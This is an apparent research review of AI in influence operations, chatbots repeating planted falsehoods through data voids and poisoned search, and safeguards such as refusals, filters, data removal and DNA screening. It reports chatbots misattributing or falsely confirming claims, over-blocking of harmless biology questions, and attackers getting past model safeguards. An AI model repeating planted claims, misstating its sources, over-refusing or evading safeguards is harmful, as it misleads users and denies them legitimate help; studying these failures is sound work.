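A few stories can spread much further than thousands of articles if influencers share them. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents a study by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who followed 11 false stories about corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 invented the stories and used social media influencers to pass them to people likely to believe them.

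The stories contained words that hardly anyone had used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier" in a story about his wife's shopping, so Linvill and Warren could count how many posts about him on X mentioned each one. In the week after a story appeared, about 8% of those posts mentioned it on average.

That is a large share for 11 stories, but some of those posts may have mocked or corrected the stories. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may be the ones that caught on. The study measures what people talked about, so it is consistent with earlier findings that such campaigns have little effect on opinions. Linvill argues that changing what people discuss can still matter, because politicians may mistake it for what people believe.

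Other operators used AI to get into real publications. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation and a Russian one. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). In Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), Linvill said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic".

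The quality of the writing mattered in this case because an editor who accepts an article gives it to all of the outlet's readers. A propagandist who can't write convincing English gains a lot from AI here, even if it produces only a hundred articles.

The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These researchers seem to have written much of what the centre published themselves, which gave the operation a credibility that ChatGPT alone could not provide.

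### Large audiences in wartime

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, shows that AI-made material can reach very large audiences. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, cites a finding that Iranian diplomatic accounts drew nearly one billion views in 50 days, about 30 times their prewar level. Many of their posts were AI-made jokes about American leaders.

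Those accounts belonged openly to Iran's diplomats, so they were propaganda but not covert influence operations. Fake accounts were widely viewed too. A separate investigation found 47 whose AI-made videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families had more than 40 million views in total, an average of about 850,000 per account. The investigators think hundreds of the videos came from only two or three prompts.

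These figures are evidence that fake accounts can find an audience. But much of the increase probably came from the war, because people worldwide were looking for news and pictures of it. A view may also last only a second or come from another fake account. In the Malaysian operation, the platform's operator received a request for one million artificial views of the prime minister's account.

Recorded Future concludes that AI sped up methods Iran already used rather than giving it new ones. It thinks the effect was clearest in propaganda, where AI made material faster to produce and better suited to foreign audiences. One group made a two-minute Lego-style animated video in about 24 hours. The group calls itself independent, though one of its members told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. Recorded Future says it is uncertain what role the state played in making the most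 popular videos.

The evidence from peacetime Britain is more mixed. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact examined 112 items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, faked audio and false answers from chatbots. People in Britain saw them tens of millions of times. Full Fact judged that 46 of the items (41%) had real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none.

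Full Fact judged what harm the items could do but did not measure how many people they hurt, and its sample was not exhaustive. If the 112 items had 70 million views in total, a hypothetical figure within Full Fact's range, that would be about one view per resident over 15 months, though heavy consumers of misinformation may have seen far more.

### Paying for reach in the American midterms

Campaigns with enough money can buy an audience. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million in total, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the project considered its figure almost certainly too low.

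Most of the AI-generated political adverts came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). A month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) warned of deepfakes and false claims. After the vote, Javaid reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that the adverts had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

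Talarico's victory is only weak evidence that the fake adverts failed, because Republicans lost heavily across the country and he might have won by more without the adverts. To measure their effect, a campaign would have to show them in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those elsewhere. Still, the result fits the small effects that researchers have found for ordinary political advertising, and it suggests that paying to reach voters is not enough to persuade them either. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026), who studies influence operations, similarly argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

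### Harm without a large audience

Some operations need to reach only one person. In the MEK-linked case, which Anthropic rated only Category Two, the operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an imitator. The operation also kept profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Anyone in Iran whom the authorities linked to these conversations could be in serious danger, however few people read them.

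Harassment can similarly succeed at a small scale. Three hundred hostile messages a day could drive a local councillor out of politics, though as many posts would go unnoticed in a national debate. Schroeder and colleagues fear that thousands of AI personas could tailor abuse to a victim's replies while appearing to be ordinary critics. This is a forecast, but operators are already using AI to choose targets. The campaign directed by the United Arab Emirates compiled detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on prominent journalists, and on United Nations experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan.

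A forged document may likewise need to fool only an official or an editor. The operator in Bangui produced forged letters that appeared to come from the Central African Republic's police and defence ministry. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, because naming them could have led security forces to act against them. The Emirati campaign wrote testimony for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its summary describes testimony given at a live session, but in the account of the case, Anthropic says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

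Fakes can also make people doubt genuine material. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported before the midterms that experts feared this doubt as much as they feared people believing fakes. In Iran, state media used AI to exaggerate the size of pro-government rallies, and people then dismissed photographs of real rallies as AI-made. An operator who wants to cause confusion may therefore not mind getting caught.

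AI also makes influence operations cheaper to buy. According to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, researchers predicted in 2023 that language models would lead to more actors and more outsourcing. Two of Anthropic's nine cases were commercial services, run by companies in France and Turkey. The Kenyan operator used the same method to advertise shops. Leaked documents suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy was building AI influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

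These businesses can grow even if their campaigns fail, because they only have to convince the client that the campaigns worked. The Malaysian platform's own dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, figures that Anthropic could not verify. A politician who sees such numbers may well pay for another campaign, and the company can use the money to build more accounts for the next client.

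## Can planted falsehoods reach people through the chatbots they ask?

A propagandist whose fake news sites have no readers can still reach people if a chatbot draws on the sites and repeats their claims. Many people now ask chatbots their questions, and search engines often show an AI-written summary above the links. An article in Lawfare argues that what AI systems absorb and repeat is a greater threat than what they create.

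A planted falsehood can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. The chatbot may search the web and rely on the false page, which can happen within hours of the page's publication. Or the model may have learned the falsehood from its training text. This second route is slower, because developers gather most of that text well before they release a model, but the error is harder to correct. A company can quickly remove a page from its search results, whereas a model may keep repeating the falsehood until someone retrains it or adds a check on its answers.

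A study in *Nature*, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is the best sign that the slow route through training data works. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think that China's control of its media has given the government some influence over the models. But that requires controlling much of a country's press, and a single invented story is far less likely to affect a model. Corrections can also reach models through training data, and models may handle a falsehood much better once that data includes fact-checks.

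### Where reliable pages are scarce

A chatbot that searches the web is most likely to repeat a planted falsehood when few reliable pages cover the question, a situation researchers call a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. If the only pages about Ulvexa are false, the chatbot has no accurate page to check them against, whereas a false page about aspirin would compete with thousands of accurate ones.

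The researchers created data voids under controlled conditions and found that a false answer was more likely when the question contained words that favoured the false claim. It was also more likely when the user encouraged a broad search that included newer sources, as a careful person might well do.

Breaking news also creates data voids, because false posts can appear before any journalist has checked the facts. *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?* (Bansal, 2025) reports that after Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated unverified claims that he was on a Ukrainian hit list. They also misidentified someone as a potential suspect. Around the same time, xAI's chatbot Grok described Kirk as "fine and active" when his death had been widely reported, so a lack of reliable pages can't explain every mistake.

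Propagandists can also create a void by inventing something nobody has written about. The Russian campaign Storm-1516 falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a Bugatti Tourbillon. Anyone who searched for his name and the car's in the first few hours would probably have found little except that claim. People do look up such stories. Jackson and Hendrix note that the Clemson University researchers who followed the campaign's stories on X also traced them into Google searches.

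### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

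Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the video. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) also reports that the accounts sharing it had shared Storm-1516 material before. The Russian embassy did not respond to a request for comment and has previously denied interfering in American elections. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), a fact check published on 21 October, reports that the real person whose name the video used said he was not the man in it.

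By then the claim had reached AI tools. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked them whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both repeated the false claim. So did Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that did not mention any such accusation.

The speed suggests that the falsehoods came through web search, because no company trains and releases a model on posts from the day before. Citations that don't support the claim, like those in the AI Overview, are a more common problem. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which the cited sources did not support one in nine claims. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, according to NPR, but a reader can't tell which without opening the sources.

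Nobody has established how long the tools kept repeating the accusation. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards in September for the midterm elections, but neither replied to NewsGuard's request for comment. The answers may have changed because the companies intervened or because fact checks appeared. X removed the original posts, but copies of the video were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

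In her Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her point about audience is hard to accept, because a chatbot repeats an accusation mainly to people who ask about it, and most of them have probably heard it already. If one in a hundred (an invented figure) of the 850,000 people who saw the video on its first day had asked an AI tool about it, about 8,500 would have received an answer. Brandt also thinks that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

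### When people check

The point about authority is more convincing, though Brandt offers no measurement of it. A dubious web page often has visible warning signs, such as an unfamiliar address or a strange mixture of stories. A chatbot's answer omits these signs and restates the claim in the same tone it uses for well-established facts. People who doubted the video are also likely to be among those who ask, and a false confirmation could do more damage to them than to someone who already believed it.

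In a fraud case in Oregon, the FBI alleges that a man posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. According to court documents quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. Search engines and AI tools sometimes identified him as a real player because he had claimed to be one on social media. He also posted screenshots of an AI Overview that described him as a member of the team.

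The women did what people are supposed to do when they suspect a fraud. But according to the documents, ordinary search engines were at fault as well as AI, so the case does not show that the women would have been safer with a list of links. An experiment could show some people a false claim on a web page and others the same claim in a chatbot's reply, to test whether people are more likely to believe the chatbot.

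### Chatbots against search engines

NPR and NewsGuard compared AI tools with ordinary search in July 2026, and NPR published the results in August. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

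NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, and the AI summaries from the first three. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion.

The chatbots did this in roughly 135 of 180 answers, or about three-quarters. All six corrected the question about the monastery. Some of the other answers were partly right. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

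To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR used a looser standard, counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, although this rule favours search engines, which could pass with a single sound link even if most people would have clicked on another.

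The AI summaries debunked most of the stories overall, but they did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the falsehood most of the time, Bing's mostly did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so Bing's poor result is based on at most 14 summaries.

NPR does not explain the gap between chatbots and summaries, but the chatbots may have done more to evaluate their sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT gave an answer noting that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots can also find a correction that exists only in another language and usually do better if the user asks them to look at the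 evidence again.

Google disagreed with the method, arguing that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Rarity is a fair objection to treating the failure rate as typical of everyday use, but it is less reassuring when 850,000 people have just watched a video and some of them want to know whether it is true.

### Why the audits disagree

Earlier tests differ widely on how easily chatbots repeat propaganda. Sadeghi (2024) reported a NewsGuard audit based on stories from fake American local news sites run from Moscow. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Academic researchers repeated part of that test a month later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* gives another figure.

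| Test | What the questions covered | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | Stories from fake local news sites | 32% repeated the falsehood |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the falsehood |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Pravda claims, from famous to obscure | 5% supported the falsehood |
| NewsGuard, test of its data filters | Claims from Russian influence operations | 20% repeated the falsehood |
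| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | About 25% did not fully debunk it |

The table can't show whether chatbots have improved, because the tests used different questions and different definitions of failure. The last figure includes answers that were partly right. NewsGuard also has an interest in the results, since it promotes its own data as a remedy.

The academic study shows most clearly how the choice of questions affects the answers. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Some questions were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and others were about details that appeared only on Pravda sites.

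| Kind of question | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's test (5 questions) | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific Pravda claims (5 questions) | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Only four of the 34 answers that cited these sites used them to support the false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site more standing than it deserves. Research by the ADM+S Centre found a similar fault in Google's summaries. Among summaries about the conspiracy theory that "15-minute cities" (a plan for putting shops and services close to homes) are a means of control, 12.5% treated the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

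A test's overall score therefore depends heavily on its mix of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 2% of answers about famous claims and 30% of answers about obscure ones. It would repeat falsehoods in about 24% of its answers if four-fifths of the test questions were about obscure claims, but only about 8% if one-fifth were.

The mix of questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood in the academic study had come from the five questions taken from NewsGuard, the failure rate on those questions would have been 13%. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with those that repeated it, which would have raised its figure. The companies may also have changed their chatbots in the weeks between the tests.

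The researchers conclude that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than successful grooming, the deliberate planting of falsehoods in training data. They are probably right about the citations, but counting links is a poor test of whether grooming has worked, because a model that learned a falsehood in training could repeat it without citing anything. The 416 answers are also weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because they come from only 13 questions and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time they were asked the same question.

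The asker's intent also matters, because showing that a tool will help someone spread a lie doesn't show that it misleads people who want the truth. For example, NewsGuard's 2024 audit included questions from an imagined user who wanted to produce propaganda. In a 2026 test of audio tools, NewsGuard got Gemini to make a podcast segment reporting a false claim about a killing in Minneapolis.

Refusals also affect the scores, because a chatbot that declines to answer neither repeats a falsehood nor corrects it. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit no longer declined any questions. NewsGuard thought this had made them more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

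### A bracelet that did not exist

Sellers have at least as much reason as governments to plant claims. In March 2026, a consumer programme on Chinese state television showed an industry insider promoting an invented smart bracelet, the Apollo-9. He used a commercial tool to generate promotional articles and published them. Within two hours, an AI system could describe the bracelet, citing articles published that day, according to 机器之心's *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026). After more fake articles appeared, including expert reviews, rankings and customer reports, two AI systems placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their health bracelet recommendations.

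The description within two hours is an ordinary case of a data void, since no reliable page about the Apollo-9 could exist. The recommendations are more worrying, because the invented bracelet ranked above real products even though plenty of reliable pages cover health bracelets. Someone who asks for a good bracelet also has no reason to check whether the Apollo-9 exists, because they first hear of it from the AI system.

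It was a demonstration, and television producers have an incentive to broadcast the attempts that worked. It does not show how often such promotion succeeds or whether anybody would have tried to buy the bracelet. However, agents in the experiment by Yu and colleagues also came to accept invented claims of many kinds. When those agents included an invented item among three recommendations, they put it first in 65% to 92% of cases, compared with about a third expected by chance.

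### Bad advice that nobody planted

Wrong instructions can also hurt people when nobody intends harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt for three months with sodium bromide, which is toxic when it builds up in the body. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks.

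The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not tell exactly what answers he got from ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It came with a note that the context mattered, but with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which a doctor presumably would have asked.

Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer that was correct for a use he did not have in mind. He could have found the same fact with a search engine, but a page about cleaning products would have made it much clearer that the advice was not about food.

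## How much of the added risk do safeguards remove?

Asking the man who poisoned himself with bromide about his purpose might have protected him, but safeguards against deliberate misuse can't depend on honest answers. Developers therefore block some requests, leave dangerous material out of training data, and limit who may use their strongest models. DNA suppliers, social media platforms and the police can also step in later.

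Refusals by AI models can remove only the risk that AI adds, while safeguards such as checks on materials can reduce the whole risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of attackers succeed without AI and 3% succeed with it. If refusals deny AI's help to half of the attackers, the average success rate falls to 2%, which removes half of the added risk. Even perfect refusals could not lower the rate below 1%. But a check on materials that stops 70% of attempts, with or without AI, would cut the rate from 3% to 0.9%, slightly below the rate without AI. Nobody has measured these rates for real attackers.

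### Refusals and filters

A model can refuse a dangerous request, or a separate filter can scan the conversation and block it. The Active Site trial ran its models without such filters, so it measured what novices can do when no filter blocks their requests. No published trial appears to have compared novices using filtered and unfiltered models, which would be the most direct way to measure how much uplift a filter removes.

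In tests, some developers' safeguards withstand misuse much better than others'. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated attackers got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in most attempts but never got past those on Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a safeguard that withstood one set of attempts may not withstand the next. Still, the result suggests that weak safeguards are partly the developer's choice.

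The companies and their testers also treat biological safeguards as imperfect. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would hold up. Anthropic described the remaining catastrophic biological risk from Mythos Preview as "very low but not negligible". The five cases of working scientists showed that a filter designed to stop novices may let a professional's research through.

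Safeguards also often restrict legitimate biology work, according to Teran's interviews with experts in the field. An example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a model receives 10 million biology questions, of which 100 come from dangerous people. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and let 5 through. It would also block about 100,000 harmless questions, more than 1,000 for every dangerous one it stopped. A developer can accept that if the alternative is a pandemic, but the blocked questions will include some about vaccines, which also protect against pandemics.

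### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model can reveal less. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with hacking material before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

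| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing hacking material from the training data lowered the new model's success rate on the test by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its gain over the old model. The released model is therefore still far more useful to a hacker than its predecessor. The effect of the removal might be larger on long attacks. If an attack needed five independent steps, each as hard as a task in the test, the version trained on hacking material would complete all five 61% of the time and the released version 35%. Being able to retry would narrow that difference.

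The small effect may be specific to hacking. A model that programs well can work out a lot about software flaws from its general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Facts about a particular pathogen are harder to work out, so removing biological data may have a larger effect, while also making the model less useful to people who study the disease. Moonshot's figures don't cover biology, so they can't show whether this is true.

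### Limits on who may use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to vetted organisations that defend software, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved partners such as the vaccine maker Moderna.

Vetting lets a company offer trusted researchers more help than it would offer the public, so filters hinder their work less. A small university laboratory or a scientist in a poorer country may find it harder to qualify than a drug company would. Access controls can also fail. Teran notes reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview within days of its announcement.

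When Fasano and colleagues wrote about Glasswing in September, about five months after its announcement, its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had comparable hacking ability. Those five months gave defenders a useful head start, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. But developers still have to fix the flaws after they are found, and users have to install the fixes.

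### What a three-month gap buys

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who uses it and for what. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this for the copies people run themselves, and users can remove the model's refusals. Safeguards on closed models therefore fully protect the public only against misuse of abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

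Open-weight models were about three months behind closed models in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting back to the day a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

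The figure depends on when the gap is measured. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

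A gap gives defenders time to prepare for a known ability before everybody has it. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can act. Programmers can repair a software flaw in days, but Teran observes that biological vulnerabilities are far harder to patch. The US government's new rules on DNA orders will take 340 days to take effect, more than three times the 93-day gap.

The gap also measures only how far an open-weight model trails the leaders, not whether it is dangerous. A model that is good enough for some harmful task stays good enough however fast the leaders move ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro already scores higher on the general index than Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. That month, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 could help people with basic training to make known weapons. A general index doesn't measure help with biology, so Kimi's score doesn't prove that it could do the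 same, but it would be unwise to plan as if it can't.

Banning open weights would also have downsides. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, cites East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without signal. It also reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. Fasano and colleagues accept that even GLM-5.3 can help people defend their systems. But most of these benefits don't require the strongest models, which raise the hardest questions about misuse.

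### Checks on DNA orders

Someone with flawless instructions for making a pathogen still needs biological material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the plan from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

The legal status of screening differs between the three main Western jurisdictions.

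| | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who may buy only from certified suppliers | Issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |

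According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the American policy requires certified suppliers to verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. DNA printers in laboratories will have to refuse jobs the software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the institution.

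NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, considers this system workable but sees a large gap in it, because it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The lone attacker people fear most would probably not have a federal grant. The policy may still affect such a person indirectly if suppliers find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

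王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder but thinks some of its key wording is vague.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, aim to extend screening beyond federally funded research. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This duty would not burden AI companies, so the signatures of American DNA manufacturers, who would have to do the screening, are more persuasive. But the manufacturers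 would also benefit, because a rule for everyone would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the proposed EU law would go further than the American policy, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that, under British guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and update the details every 18 months. A supplier that ignores this guidance faces no comparable penalty. There is no binding worldwide standard, but Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could affect about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers want American customers. China has no national policy, but its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke say they screen.

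Nobody has published a figure for how many attacks screening has prevented, and one would be hard to calculate because someone who expects to be caught may never place an order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the targets that the funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random would catch it 72% of the time. That would be a large improvement for a country with no checks, but a dangerous order would still have a more than one in four chance of getting through.

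The screening software also needs constant updating. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that in one published test, screening programs did not reliably recognise every dangerous sequence, and the developers then improved them. It summarises a RAND report from August 2026 that proposes nine overlapping defences. RAND's analysts think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but mostly won't stop a government, which has its own laboratories and suppliers, so other countries have to deter it instead. Some of the defences would take more than four years to build.

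RAND also recommends that AI companies, DNA suppliers and public agencies pool their warning signs, because each may see only one piece of evidence that looks harmless on its own. The attack in Tumbler Ridge showed that a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. But far more people write about violence than commit it, and if companies reported more users to the police, novelists, worried parents and people in distress might stop confiding in chatbots.

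### Safeguards against false content

Refusals work less well against propaganda than against questions about pathogens. A request for 50 posts praising a minister looks the same whether it comes from a covert operation or the minister's press office. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it less persuasive in the conspiracy experiments, but a propagandist who runs a chatbot has no reason to add that instruction.

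Labels of origin are meant to show how a picture, recording or text was made. A camera or program can attach a signed record to a file, or a generator can put a hidden mark in its output that software recognises. Honest publishers will use such labels, but makers of fakes can choose tools that don't add them. Labels are therefore better at proving that a photograph is genuine than at exposing a forgery. Once enough cameras and news organisations use them, they are a promising way to answer people who dismiss true evidence as AI-made.

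Labels seem less useful for text, because a misleading article can influence people even when they think an AI wrote it. If labels become common, people may also take a missing label as a sign that the content is real.

Platforms can look for groups of accounts that act together, instead of judging each post, because the coordination that makes a campaign effective can also reveal it. The agents in the simulated election campaign mostly re-shared one another's posts, and the French network's websites published nearly identical articles almost simultaneously, which independent newsrooms are unlikely to do by chance. Agents that vary their wording and timing would be harder to detect, and no published test appears to show how many such groups a large platform misses.

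This method avoids some of the free speech problem, because the platform doesn't have to decide what is true. But trade unions, fan clubs and protest movements also post the same message at the same time. If a platform removes their accounts by mistake, it silences real people, including protesters whom a government may want silenced.

Removing accounts also does little to counter what they have already published, as the experiment with the invented Rowan wristband showed, so platforms need to spread corrections as well.

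Identity checks aim to limit how many accounts one operator can run. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no evidence that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts, while users had moved to foreign websites and anonymous speech had suffered. The rule also left companies holding personal data that hackers could steal. Because the rule targeted insults by real people, it is an imperfect guide to how well checks would work against thousands of fake personas. A system that confirms only that an account belongs to some person, without revealing which, would protect privacy better. For an activist in Iran, though, even a small chance that the authorities could link the account to a name may be too great a risk.

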